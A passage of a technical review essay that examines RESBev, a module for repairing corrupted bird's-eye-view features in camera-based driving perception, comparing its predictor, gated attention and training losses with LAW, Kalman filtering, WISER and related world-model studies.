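| Temporal attention | Past and current | 20.17 |
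| Recurrent fusion | Past and current | 22.31 |
| Prediction alone | Past only | 30.11 |

Using the past helps in every case, and prediction helps most. However, it is unclear which host model produced these scores. The text names LSS, but the first and last scores are identical to those given for SimpleBEV elsewhere in the paper. SimpleBEV averages 15.53% without repair over the five corruptions used in training, and scores 30.11% with prediction alone. The corresponding scores for LSS are 9.96% and 26.67%.

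The whole table most likely describes SimpleBEV. If the two aggregation methods were run on LSS instead, the fair comparison would be with 26.67%. Prediction would still come first, but its lead over recurrent fusion would shrink from 7.8 points to 4.4.

The comparison also favours prediction, because prediction used only the clean past frame while the other methods also had to handle a corrupted one. An attention model with enough training on corrupted frames could learn to rely mostly on the past, so the gap depends on how the aggregation methods were trained.

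### How much better than a copy?

Zhuo and colleagues conclude from this test that robustness comes mainly from prediction. The test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that any method does well if it uses a clean past frame and leaves out the damaged one. The obvious check would be to shift the previous features to account for ego-motion and pass them to the task head with no learned forecast, but RESBev's published comparisons don't include it.

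Such a copy would be almost exact for parked vehicles but would fail for moving ones, since a 4.5-metre car that has driven 5 metres no longer overlaps its old position. The difference between the copy and RESBev's prediction would therefore show how much the network has learned about traffic.

Copying the last observed features is hard to beat over short periods. In *JEPAhead*, Petrini, Pincinato and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the features of videos from the CARLA driving simulator up to 4 seconds ahead. They used each forecast to pick out the true future from 591 candidates, and compared the result with that of copying.

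| Method | Correct for the first half second | Correct for the last half second |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor | 91.4% | 51.3% |
| Predictor with a sixth of the parameters | 84.8% | 40.3% |
| Last observed features | 85.8% | 35.9% |

Over the first half second, the full predictor was less than 6 points better than copying, and the small predictor was slightly worse than copying. The advantage of forecasting grew with time. Extending the most recent change in a straight line got 24.8% correct over the whole period, compared with 55.3% for copying.

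These results apply only partly to RESBev. Petrini and colleagues used camera-view features and gave the network no information about the car's actions, so their copy baseline couldn't account for ego-motion. A copy baseline on a BEV grid could, which would probably make it stronger. RESBev also predicts only about half a second ahead, where copying works best, so its predictor may add less than the comparison with aggregation suggests.

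Forecasts can also improve features without improving the output much. Petrini and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict object classes from real features, then applied it to forecast ones. In image regions where the class had changed, the mean IoU was 0.16 with forecast features and 0.13 with copied ones.

### A planning method turned into a repair

RESBev's predictor closely resembles one from research on planning. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, wanted to improve networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Their method, LAW, adds a prediction task to the training:

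1. An encoder computes features from the current images, and the planner uses them to choose waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.
2. LAW attaches the waypoints to every feature vector, and a transformer predicts the features of a future frame.
3. Training compares the prediction with the features that the encoder computes from the actual future frame, and penalises the squared difference.

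The future frame provides the training target, so the task needs no human labels. The planner chooses its path before LAW makes the prediction, so LAW improves driving only through what the encoder and planner learn in training. In the version with BEV features, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell from 0.54 to 0.49 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.25% to 0.19%. When the transformer received the features without the waypoints, the distance fell only to 0.52 metres, so most of the gain depended on information about the car's movement.

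LAW predicts a future frame's features from the current frame and the car's planned path. RESBev applies the same operation one frame earlier, predicting the current frame's features from the previous frame and the motion the car has already made. This task is easier because the motion is measured rather than planned. However, RESBev also uses the predicted features to drive, so a bad prediction can put a vehicle in the wrong place on the map, whereas in LAW it gives the encoder a worse training signal.

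LAW's tests offer some support for using a transformer. The path error was 0.71 metres without any prediction task and about the same, 0.70 metres, when a single linear layer made the prediction. A two-layer network that processed each feature vector separately cut the error to 0.64 metres, and a transformer, which can exchange information between vectors, cut it to 0.61. This exchange matters even more in RESBev, because ego-motion moves objects from one token to another. However, LAW's tests used only one vector per camera, so they don't show how well a transformer can shift features across a grid.

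Li and colleagues also varied how far ahead LAW predicts. The path error was lowest, at 0.58 metres, when it predicted 1.5 seconds ahead. At 10 seconds the error was 0.72 metres, and the benefit had disappeared. At half a second it was 0.61 metres, which they attribute to the scene changing too little to teach the network much. Half a second makes the prediction too easy for training, but an easy prediction is desirable when the goal is to repair corrupted features.

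### Is this a world model?

Li and colleagues define a world model as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. RESBev's predictor meets that definition but not Feng and colleagues' broader one, because it doesn't simulate different possible actions. It receives one measured motion, predicts one step, and then uses the next camera frame.

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of the idea. Its system drives according to spoken-style instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection", some of which are dangerous in the current situation. A world model predicts the next 2.5 seconds in five steps, assuming the car obeys. The driving network uses these predictions to decide whether to follow the instruction, delay it or override it.

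Xie and colleagues also tested whether their predictions depend on the car's actions. With the true actions as input, the predicted features differed from the real ones by an average of 0.42 after half a second. The difference rose to 0.47 when they set the actions to zero and to 0.44 when they swapped left and right. The same test would be informative for RESBev. If setting the ego-motion to zero barely changed the IoU, the network would be reproducing a blurred version of the old scene and learning little about how the scene moves.

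The revised paper's term, "latent dynamics predictor", is therefore more accurate, and it also makes clear that RESBev cannot explore alternative futures.

### What one past frame leaves open

A single frame doesn't directly show how fast anything is moving. Suppose a van was 12 metres ahead in the previous frame, and the car has driven 5 metres in the half second since. If the van is parked, it is now 7 metres ahead. If it is driving in the same direction at 10 m/s, it is still 12 metres ahead, and if it is approaching at 10 m/s, it is only 2 metres away. All three cases can produce very similar features in the previous frame.

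The network can use indirect clues to the van's motion, such as whether it stood in a traffic lane or at the kerb and which way it faced. Two past frames would be much more informative, because the change in position between them reveals the speed. For this reason, Xie and colleagues encode two consecutive camera frames into every state of their world model, which gives each state 0.25 seconds of motion.

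Han and colleagues measured how much their detector's velocity estimates improved when it also used earlier frames. Its average velocity error was 0.936 m/s with the current frame alone, 0.473 m/s with one earlier frame, 0.397 m/s with two and 0.343 m/s with sixteen. Most of the improvement came from adding the first extra frame. Over half a second, an error of 0.936 m/s shifts an object's predicted position by about 0.47 metres, or roughly one grid cell. The error can be much larger than average for a fast car.

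RESBev's problem may be smaller with some host models. LSS computes its features from one frame, so they contain no direct record of motion. FIERY and BEVFormer combine several frames, so their previous features may include some information about speed. During a long period of corruption, the reconstructed features could also carry motion information forward from earlier steps, if the network learns to store it.

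The model can't predict objects that weren't visible before, however long the history is. When the car drives 5 metres forward, 10 of the grid's 200 rows cover new ground at the far edge. A cyclist who was hidden behind a van can also appear close to the car, where an error matters more.

Even with good information about speed, the future can be uncertain, because a car waiting at a junction might turn left or drive straight on. RESBev predicts only one set of features, and squared error, the usual penalty for training such a network, encourages it to predict an average of the possible outcomes.

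Suppose a car is equally likely to have gone in either of two directions, and a feature is 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere. If the network predicts one direction, it is right half the time. When it is wrong, the feature is off by 1 in both places, so the expected squared error at each place is 0.5. If it predicts 0.5 in both places, the squared error at each is always 0.25. The average has half the expected error, even though it represents a faint car in two places, which never occurs. A task head that marks only probabilities above 50% could then leave the car off the map.

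If the chance of turning left is 70%, the same reasoning gives 0.7 on the left and 0.3 straight ahead, and the less likely position would probably disappear from the map. A planner should account for both positions. One solution is to predict several possible scenes, each with a probability. Zhuo and colleagues list this kind of prediction, along with better uncertainty estimates, as future work.

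### When predictions build on predictions

If the corruption lasts, RESBev uses each frame's reconstructed features as the history for the next. Zhuo and colleagues test this over sequences of up to 50 frames. An error in one frame can then affect all later ones. If a network underestimates a car's movement by 0.25 metres in each frame, and the corrupted frames contain nothing to correct it, the car's predicted position is off by 2.5 metres after ten frames.

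Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that accumulated error only partly explains why long predictions fail. In their account, world models produce a plausible-looking continuation of a movement without accounting for the forces behind it, such as friction. They call this kinematic prediction, as opposed to dynamic prediction, which would respond to those forces.

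They tested this with DreamerV3, a widely used world model, on a simulated two-legged walker. For a predicted sequence of *T* steps, they calculated

$$\text{iKCE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\lVert \hat x_{t+1}-\operatorname{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *x̂ₜ* contains the walker's predicted height and vertical speed, and kin(*x̂ₜ*) is where the walker would be one step later at constant velocity. The measure shows how much the predicted motion departs from constant velocity. The friction of the ground was then varied between 0.1 and 1.7. If the model accounts for friction, the measure should change when the ground becomes slippery enough to disrupt the walk.

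In the physics simulator, the walker's performance fell below half its normal level at a friction of 0.2, and its motion became less steady on slippery ground. The world model's predictions over 64 steps (1.6 seconds) showed no significant change at any friction level. Over 16 steps (about 0.4 seconds), friction made no clear difference even in the physics simulator, because slipping takes time to build up.

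Schäfer and colleagues didn't test a driving model, and a walking figure is a poor stand-in for traffic. Their result for short sequences is still mildly encouraging for RESBev, whose single step covers a similar time. RESBev also measures the car's own motion, including any skid, but not the motion of other vehicles. If snow covers the cameras while the car ahead brakes on ice, a network that learned mostly from dry roads could predict that the car will stop sooner than it does, and repeat the mistake in every frame.

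Limited input may also explain DreamerV3's poor predictions. The model received only five observations before each prediction, less than one full cycle of the walker's steps, and these may not have shown how slippery the ground was. RESBev's one previous frame would provide even less information about how well other vehicles can brake.

### Other ways to fill gaps from history

VideoBEV deals with missing frames. A missing frame doubles the interval between its neighbours, so a network that assumes regular intervals will misestimate speeds. If a car moves 10 metres in one second, its speed is 10 m/s, but a network that assumes an interval of half a second will estimate 20 m/s. When Han and colleagues removed half of the frames, the velocity error increased by about 55%. They then gave the part of the network that estimates velocity a learned encoding of the time between frames, which reduced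 the error by about 25%.

RESBev could face a related problem because its ego-motion vector describes how far the car has moved and turned, which doesn't always indicate how much time has passed. If the car is waiting at a red light, its ego-motion is zero after both half a second and two seconds, but crossing traffic has moved four times as far after two seconds. Unless the vector also includes the time interval, the predictor can't distinguish the two cases.

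A more closely related method comes from cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside equipment share what their sensors observe through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A vehicle around the corner might see a cyclist hidden from a car's own cameras, but the car loses that information if the radio connection fails. *V2X-INCOP*, the system in *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (2023), predicts the missing features from earlier transmissions.

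In normal operation, the participants exchange intermediate features, and an attention step combines them with the receiving car's own. When a transmission is interrupted, V2X-INCOP predicts the current features from those of several past time steps. The prediction model works at several spatial scales and adapts to the state of the connection over that period. The attention step then combines the predicted features with the rest as if they came from an additional participant.

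V2X-INCOP and RESBev both predict current features from old ones and then combine the prediction with current data. V2X-INCOP has the advantage of a longer history, which can show how fast objects are moving. The receiving car's own cameras also still work, so a poor prediction affects only part of the available information. What to replace is also easier to identify in V2X-INCOP, because the data from an interrupted transmission is missing. A foggy or attacked frame still produces a full set of features, and RESBev has to determine which of them are worth using.

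## Combining the prediction with the corrupted frame

If a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van between two frames, the predicted prior still shows an empty road, so a system that leaves out the current frame misses the cyclist. The current images may show the cyclist, but if they are corrupted, they may also hide a real vehicle or show one that doesn't exist, and a system that relies on them lets the corruption back into the map.

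### Weighting each source by its expected error

The simplest solution to this problem is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It weights a prediction and a measurement by how large an error each is likely to contain. If *x̄* is the predicted distance to a van and *z* is the measured distance, the combined estimate *x̂* is

$$\hat x=\bar x+K\,(z-\bar x),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

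Here *P* and *R* are the variances (average squared errors) of the prediction and the measurement, respectively. When the measurement is much more accurate than the prediction, *K* is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. When the measurement is much less accurate, *K* is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the prediction.

Suppose the prediction puts the van 7 metres ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, so *P* = 1, and the camera measures 9 metres. In clear weather the camera's typical error is 0.5 metres, which gives *R* = 0.25, *K* = 0.8 and an estimate of 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 8.6 metres. In fog its typical error is 3 metres, which gives *R* = 9, *K* = 0.1 and an estimate of 7.2 metres.

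The filter also updates *P*. Each measurement reduces it to (1 − *K*)*P*, and each prediction increases it. If every prediction adds 1 to the variance and the fog persists, *K* rises from 0.10 in the first foggy frame to 0.17 in the second and levels off at about 0.28. The filter gives the foggy measurements more weight because the prediction becomes less certain as the last good measurement gets older.

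All of this depends on *P* and *R*, which are both unknown in a camera-based system. *R* changes when the car enters fog, and an attack can shift the measurement while the image still looks clear. *P* is hard to estimate for a learned predictor. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the internal state of a world model in the CARLA simulator. Its AUC, the chance that a state with an obstacle gets a higher score than one without, was 0.85 for states that included the current observation but fell to 0.71 after 15 steps of prediction alone.

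They also checked whether the planner's uncertainty estimate, the disagreement within an ensemble of models, revealed that the world model was losing track of obstacles. It gave no warning. As an obstacle detector, it had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. The study used a single training run, so the exact numbers may not generalise.

Even the right variances wouldn't help with the cyclist, because the filter assumes that the prediction and the measurement describe the same object, and a new object has no predicted position to correct.

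### How RESBev adds the current frame

RESBev learns the weighting from data. In the revised version, Zhuo and colleagues compute the reconstructed features as

$$\hat f_t=p_t+\alpha\cdot A\big(p_t,\;B(\tilde o_t)\big)$$

As before, *pₜ* is the predicted prior and *B*(*õₜ*) stands for the features from the corrupted frame. *A* is a cross-attention step that retrieves information from those features, and α is the gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1. The calculation goes as follows:

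1. Linear layers convert both sets of features to 256 numbers per cell, and the module adds a learned vector that encodes each cell's position.
2. Every cell of the prior supplies a query *q*. Every cell of the corrupted grid supplies a key *k*, which the module compares with the queries, and a value *v*, which contains the information to retrieve.
3. For cell *i*, the module turns the match between its query and each key into a weight, then adds up the values with those weights:

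$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\,\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d\,\big)},\qquad r_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

4. A two-layer network computes the gate from the retrieved features *r*.
5. The module multiplies the retrieved features by the gate and adds the result to the prior.

Eight attention heads carry out step 3 in parallel on different parts of the vectors, and *d* is the number of values each head compares.

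The query comes from the prior, so the prediction helps determine what the module retrieves. This works well for a van already in the prior, because the module can find matching features nearby and correct the van's position. It works less well for an object that has just appeared, such as the cyclist, because the query there describes an empty road and the module has to retrieve very different features. The position vectors may solve this by letting the network learn to retrieve whatever is in the same cell.

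The weights for each cell also add up to 1, so the attention step always returns something, even if every part of the current frame is bad. In the first version, the keys and values included both the reconstructed features from the previous frame and the corrupted current ones, so attention could have retrieved older, cleaner information instead. The revised formula drops the previous frame's features, so only the gate can keep bad features out.

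The system itself probably did not change. Both versions report identical repaired scores for LSS, SimpleBEV and GaussianLSS under all ten corruptions, and retraining a different module would be unlikely to reproduce thirty averages to two decimals. The revision probably corrects the description, although the first description could be the accurate one.

RESBev's formula also lacks the Kalman filter's subtraction of the prediction from the measurement. Because of that subtraction, setting *K* = 1 in the Kalman filter replaces the prediction with the measurement, whereas RESBev at α = 1 still adds the retrieved features to the full prior. If the prior contains a van that has since driven away, the attention step has to learn to produce features that cancel the predicted ones.

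### One cell with two possible explanations

Suppose each cell has a single feature and the task head marks a vehicle when that feature exceeds 0.5. The prior for one cell is 0.1, which predicts empty road, and the attention step retrieves 0.8 from the current frame. The reconstructed feature is 0.1 + 0.8α.

| What caused the reading | Gate 0.1 | Gate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| False reading, the road is empty | 0.18, correctly empty | 0.82, false vehicle |
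| Real car that has just appeared | 0.18, car missed | 0.82, car found |

Any gate value below 0.5 misses the real car, and any above 0.5 creates the false one. The same problem arises in reverse when the prior contains a van and the current frame doesn't, because the van may have driven off or fog may have hidden it.

A useful gate therefore has to use other evidence. A real car usually changes a compact block of cells in a consistent way, while random noise changes scattered cells. Haze across the whole image would also suggest corruption. A gate can learn these patterns from training data, but it can't distinguish between two causes that produce the same features.

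Zhuo and colleagues don't report any gate values. A simple table of the average gate for clean, foggy and attacked frames would show whether it adapts as intended. The IoU scores in the revised version offer some indirect evidence, here for SimpleBEV:

| Current frame | Without repair (%) | With RESBev (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.70 | 55.91 |
| Fog, mildest | 22.42 | 33.83 |
| Fog, harshest | 12.37 | 33.64 |
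| Camera crash, mildest | 23.88 | 33.71 |
| Camera crash, harshest | 11.24 | 33.76 |
| Not used (prediction alone) | – | 30.11 |

With a clean frame, RESBev matches the host model, which it could not do from the prediction alone. Even the mildest fog lowers the score by 22 points, but much heavier fog lowers it by only another 0.2. A gate that weighted each frame by its quality should produce a more gradual decline. Either the gate blocks almost all of the frame even when corruption is mild, or the system handles clean frames in some other way.

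### Attention used on features it supposedly can't filter

Zhuo and colleagues reject temporal attention because they think it can't filter out subtly attacked features, but their own reconstructor uses attention to retrieve information from those same features.

Attention has a more limited role in RESBev, where it only adds information to a prior that the attack can't affect, and the gate limits how much it adds. If the retrieved features would lower a cell's vehicle score by 2, a gate of 0.1 reduces the drop to 0.2.

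This reply only works if the gate closes during an attack. The gate's input is the output of the attention step, which comes from the attacked features, so if those features were indistinguishable from clean ones, the gate would stay as open as it does for a clean frame. But under FGSM, SimpleBEV with RESBev averages 31.09%, close to the 30.11% from prediction alone and far from the 55.91% on clean frames, which suggests that the system does respond differently to attacked features.

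This is less surprising than it sounds, because tiny shifts in the earlier example with 64 features added up to a large change in the vehicle score. A network sensitive to that combination of features could easily detect the attack, however small the mean squared error. But a temporal attention model could presumably learn to do the same with the same training, which weakens the case against temporal attention. An attacker could also include the gate in the gradient calculation and try to keep it open, since the gate is itself a learned network.

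### Can the gate exclude a single camera?

When only the rear camera fails, the ideal repair would use the prediction for the area behind the car and the current images everywhere else. Whether RESBev can do this depends on a detail of its gate.

Zhuo and colleagues describe the gate as channel-wise, where a channel is one of the numbers in each cell's feature vector, taken across the whole grid. This description fits two designs. The gate may have one factor per channel for the entire grid, in which case lowering a factor to exclude the rear camera also excludes good information from the front. Or the two-layer network may run separately on every cell, giving each cell its own factors, so that the gate can close behind the car and stay open elsewhere.

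The attention step could partly compensate by retrieving weaker features for the rear cells, but the scores show little sign of this. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the mildest camera crash leaves four cameras working and the harshest leaves one. If RESBev made good use of the working cameras, it should score much higher in the mildest crash, but with SimpleBEV it scores 33.71% in the mildest and 33.76% in the harshest. With LSS and BEVFormer, the two levels also differ by less than 0.2 points.

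This evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhuo and colleagues chose their own severity levels, which may differ from Xie's. SimpleBEV without repair also loses more than half its score at the mildest crash level. Two missing cameras wouldn't seem to explain a drop that large, so the damage may extend beyond the part of the grid those cameras cover.

### What the reconstructor contributes

To measure how much this second stage contributes, Zhuo and colleagues compared the prediction alone with the complete module. The table combines results from both versions, and the first and last columns are averages over the five corruptions used in training.

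| Host model | No repair (%) | Prediction alone (%) | Prediction and reconstructor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 9.96 | 26.67 | 29.02 |
| SimpleBEV | 15.53 | 30.11 | 32.80 |
| GaussianLSS | 16.12 | 29.16 | 31.59 |
| FIERY | 12.08 | 29.79 | 31.98 |
| BEVFormer | 23.42 | 35.48 | 38.82 |

The reconstructor adds 2.2 to 3.3 points. Prediction accounts for 78% to 89% of the total improvement, depending on the host. With BEVFormer, prediction alone exceeds the roughly 30% where the other four hosts level off. BEVFormer's use of earlier frames may help, although FIERY uses them too.

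The two versions describe the prediction-only test differently. In the first, Zhuo and colleagues say that the test's scores come from the nuScenes validation set, without naming a corruption, while the full module's scores are averages over corrupted frames. This matters less than it might seem, because a prediction from a clean history is the same whatever happens to the current frame. The full module's LSS scores match those for the first corrupted frame in the tests on consecutive frames, so it had a clean history too.

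A more serious uncertainty is where the extra points come from. The reconstructor is supposed to retrieve valid information from the current frame, so it should help more when the frame contains more of it. But with SimpleBEV, the gain over the prediction is almost constant. The reconstructor adds 3.7 points in the mildest fog and 3.5 in the harshest, and 3.6 points in the mildest camera crash and 3.7 in the harshest, when most of the cameras have failed.

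The extra trained layers may just sharpen the prediction. If the first version's formula is correct, the module could also use the previous frame's full-resolution features to recover detail that the predictor lost when it compressed them. Running the reconstructor with a blank current frame would show how much of the gain remains without new information. Fixing the gate at a constant value would show whether a learned gate is needed.

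IoU over all vehicles also can't show whether the reconstructor recovers objects that have just appeared, which is the reason for including it. These objects make up a small share of the marked cells, so a system could miss most of them and still score well. The relevant test would count only vehicles that were absent from the previous frame.

### Rejecting bad input instead

Another approach is to check the current input and discard it if it looks wrong. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, WISER, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. They mainly tested it with DreamerV3, whose world model supplies the internal state from which a driving agent chooses its actions.

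DreamerV3 first predicts a probability distribution *p* over its next internal state *z* from the history. It then uses the new sensor data to produce a revised distribution *q*. WISER measures the difference as surprise, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

In a simplified example, the state is either "lane clear" or "lane blocked", with predicted probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the sensor data changes these to 80% and 20%, the surprise is 0.04. If it reverses them to 10% and 90%, the surprise is 1.76, about 40 times as high. In simulation, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rises with noise intensity.

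With several sensors, WISER looks for the combination that produces the least surprise. The CARLA agent has seven: lidar, a front camera, a collision sensor and four top-down views of the road. Checking every combination would take 127 evaluations, so WISER uses a shortcut that needs at most 14:

1. It calculates the surprise for each sensor on its own.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
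3. It switches them off one by one in that order, and recalculates the surprise for the remaining ones each time.
4. It uses the internal state with the lowest surprise found in any of these steps.

A missing sensor could itself cause surprise, so the training randomly removes sensors to prepare the model for this.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested three driving tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They disrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, random contrast changes or delayed images. WISER generally kept the highest reward (the simulator's score for how well the agent drives), while the unprotected agent's reward often fell to zero or below. With Gaussian noise, WISER performed about as well as an agent trained on that noise.

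At least one sensor always remained intact, which suits a method that chooses among sensors, but fog or darkness would affect all six cameras of a nuScenes car at once. Delayed images lowered the reward of every agent, including WISER. An old image resembles the model's recent inputs, so it may cause little surprise.

Choosing the least surprising sensors also favours those that agree with the prediction. If only one camera shows the cyclist coming out from behind the van, switching that camera off may give the lowest surprise. The same problem arises with the cell that has two explanations, but the consequences can be worse here because WISER discards everything from the camera.

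Selecting whole sensors would still help RESBev, because LSS can build its grid from the remaining cameras. The gate would then no longer have to separate good sectors of the grid from bad ones.

### Switching to the prediction

An agent with a single sensor cannot switch to another, so WISER checks whether each frame is usable. It measures how badly the world model reconstructs the image without using the history, and accepts the frame if the error is below a threshold set five standard deviations from the average in normal driving. Otherwise, it denoises the frame with the world model and checks again. If the second check also fails, the agent continues from the predicted state.

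When WISER accepts a frame again, it resets the context, realigning the internal state with the new observation. This corrects errors that accumulated while the agent relied on predictions. Kwon and colleagues' world model, for example, gradually lost obstacles during such a period. But if WISER accepts a bad frame by mistake, the reset replaces a usable prediction with corrupted information.

Five standard deviations is a generous limit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the reconstruction error in normal driving averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold is 0.04. An adversarial attack with a budget of 4/255 changes each value by at most 0.016, so if the reconstruction stayed the same, the error would reach at most 0.036 and WISER would accept the frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested no adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether WISER could detect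 one.

On the four-lane road, WISER scored higher under every type of noise shown than the unprotected agent, a median filter and another world model designed to suppress noise. Increasing the share of corrupted frames generally did more harm than making the noise stronger.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other ways to decide when to reject a frame. One was KL surprise. The other was an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise. These are the average rewards on the four-lane road when 75% of the frames were corrupted:

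| Corruption | Trained classifier | KL surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Contrast and brightness jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did best with the noise it had been trained on and coped well with occlusion, but failed badly with the other three types of corruption. Surprise was less effective at its best but much more consistent across corruption types. This supports detecting corruption by comparing the input with a prediction, because no training set can include every fault a camera might develop. However, the rewards varied widely, with standard deviations between 131 and 634.

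Another test used a method close to a Kalman filter with a fixed *K*. To denoise, the agent blended the observation that the world model predicted with the actual one. Averaged over the five corruptions, blending earned a reward of 322 at the lower of two noise intensities and 270 at the higher, compared with 251 and 208 for Restormer, an image restoration network. Blending did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though the variation was again large. A fixed blend may therefore be a reasonable baseline for RESBev's learned gate, provided that a separate check removes the worst frames first.

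WISER also worked with Cosmos Predict 2.5, a video generator from Nvidia. Zollicoffer and colleagues distorted 75% of an input video and had the model continue it. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810, with the largest gain for jitter, from 0.719 to 0.812. But the video showed a robot arm pouring liquid into a glass, and the score measures visual quality and consistency, so the result is little evidence of whether a driving system would find a van in fog.

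The final CARLA experiment involved an unfamiliar event, such as an accident or a blocked road. An agent with no special response failed every time. When the researchers prescribed a response, such as pulling over, the agent still failed in 63% of cases because the unfamiliar images disrupted its internal state. With WISER, the failure rate fell to 8%. The agent could carry out the manoeuvre from a stable prediction, but the decision to make it had to come from outside WISER, which may reject the images that show the blocked road.

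## Training the repair module and attaching it to an existing model

RESBev's predictor and gate learn to recognise fog and to move a van across the grid from pairs of frames that Zhuo and colleagues damage on purpose, not from built-in rules. The choice of pairs and training penalties therefore largely determines what the module can do in a car.

### One training pair

Suppose two consecutive frames show the parked van, first 12 metres ahead and then 7. In the revised version of the paper, training on this pair goes as follows:

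1. Corrupt the six current images with a randomly chosen corruption. This happens for every pair.
2. Keep the six earlier images clean with probability π, and otherwise corrupt them too.
3. Run the host's encoder *B* on the earlier images, the corrupted current images and the clean current images.
4. Compute the predicted prior *pₜ* from the earlier features and the ego-motion, then combine it with the corrupted features to get the reconstructed features *f̂ₜ*.
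5. Compare *pₜ* and *f̂ₜ* with the clean features *fₜ*, and compare the task head's output with the annotated vehicles *yₜ*.

Step 5 produces three losses, which training adds together:

$$\mathcal L_p=\operatorname{MSE}\big(p_t,\operatorname{sg}(f_t)\big),\quad \mathcal L_r=\operatorname{MSE}\big(\hat f_t,\operatorname{sg}(f_t)\big),\quad \mathcal L_{\text{task}}=\ell\big(H(\hat f_t),y_t\big)$$

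$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_p\,\mathcal L_p+\lambda_r\,\mathcal L_r$$

*H* is the host's task head, ℓ is the task loss, and λₚ and λᵣ weight the two feature losses. Training uses the clean current features only as a target, never as input to the module.

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the clean features as a constant. Suppose the prediction for one feature is 0.3 and the clean value is 0.5. Training could shrink the squared error by raising the prediction or by changing the encoder so that the clean value falls. The second would make the target worse to match a bad prediction. The stop-gradient prevents this, so this comparison can only change the prediction.

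The task loss matters because features are brittle. Cross-entropy, a common task loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. In the earlier toy cell, the attack that removed the vehicle barely changed the squared error but would raise cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.80. The much larger but harmless shift would leave cross-entropy at 0.51.

Vehicles also contribute little to the feature losses, because MSE weights every cell equally and a car fills only about 36 of the grid's 40,000 cells. Even 20 cars cover less than 2% of the grid. The values of λₚ and λᵣ therefore determine how much of the training goes into road and empty space. Zhuo and colleagues don't report λₚ, λᵣ or π, which makes the procedure hard to reproduce exactly.

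Pairs with two corrupted frames prepare the module for a car that sets off in bad weather. They are the hardest pairs because the prediction loss trains the module to predict clean features that may not be fully present in either frame. In the formulas, each frame gets its own random corruption, so a pair can combine fog in the earlier frame with washed-out images in the current one, whereas real fog would affect both.

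### The first version's objective

The first version of the paper describes training quite differently. There, Zhuo and colleagues want to maximise the likelihood of the data, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the noisy observations and the correct labels, given the car's motion. Calculating it exactly would require adding up the probabilities over every possible grid of features. They instead maximise a lower bound, a quantity that can't exceed the logarithm of the likelihood. With consistent time indices, each frame contributes

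$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E_q\big[&\log \Pr(\tilde o_t\mid p_t)+\log \Pr(y_t\mid \hat f_t)\\&-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat f_t\mid \tilde o_t,\hat f_{t-1},p_t)\,\|\,\Pr(\hat f_t\mid \hat f_{t-1},p_t)\big)\\&-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(p_t\mid \hat f_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\|\,\Pr(p_t\mid a_{t-1})\big)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here *q* stands for the distributions that the predictor and the reconstructor produce. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and WISER also uses it to measure surprise.

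The first term rewards a prior that explains the noisy camera data. The next rewards reconstructed features that lead to the correct labels, as the task loss does in the revision. The first KL term penalises reconstructions that depart from what the model predicted before it used the current frame, which limits the influence of a bad image. The last KL term penalises the prior for departing from a distribution that depends only on the ego-motion.

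Ego-motion contains no information about where the van was, so this last penalty discourages the prior from using the previous frame, even though the predictor is meant to use it. In world models such as DreamerV3, the expected next state also depends on the history.

The first term is also poorly suited to learning clean features. Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.8 but drops to 0 in a random 40% of frames. The guess with the lowest squared error is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, a value found in neither the clean nor the damaged images. In principle, a network that turns the prior into images could do this dimming itself and leave the prior clean. But if the previous frame was also foggy, a prior that preserves the fog predicts the current image better than one that describes the clear street. Only the label term discourages this, and it covers only vehicles.

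RESBev probably wasn't trained this way. The predictor's decoder outputs BEV features, and the described architecture has no part that turns them into the camera images the first term would need. The formula also omits clean features. The two versions report identical scores, which suggests that they describe the same trained modules. If so, the revised losses are more likely to be the ones used, because they could be implemented directly.

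### From two frames to a long sequence

In training, the history always comes from the host's encoder. During a long corruption, it comes from RESBev's own previous reconstruction, which the module was never trained on. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same mismatch in generated video, where small errors compound into drift. The mismatch is called exposure bias, and always supplying the true history in training is called teacher forcing.

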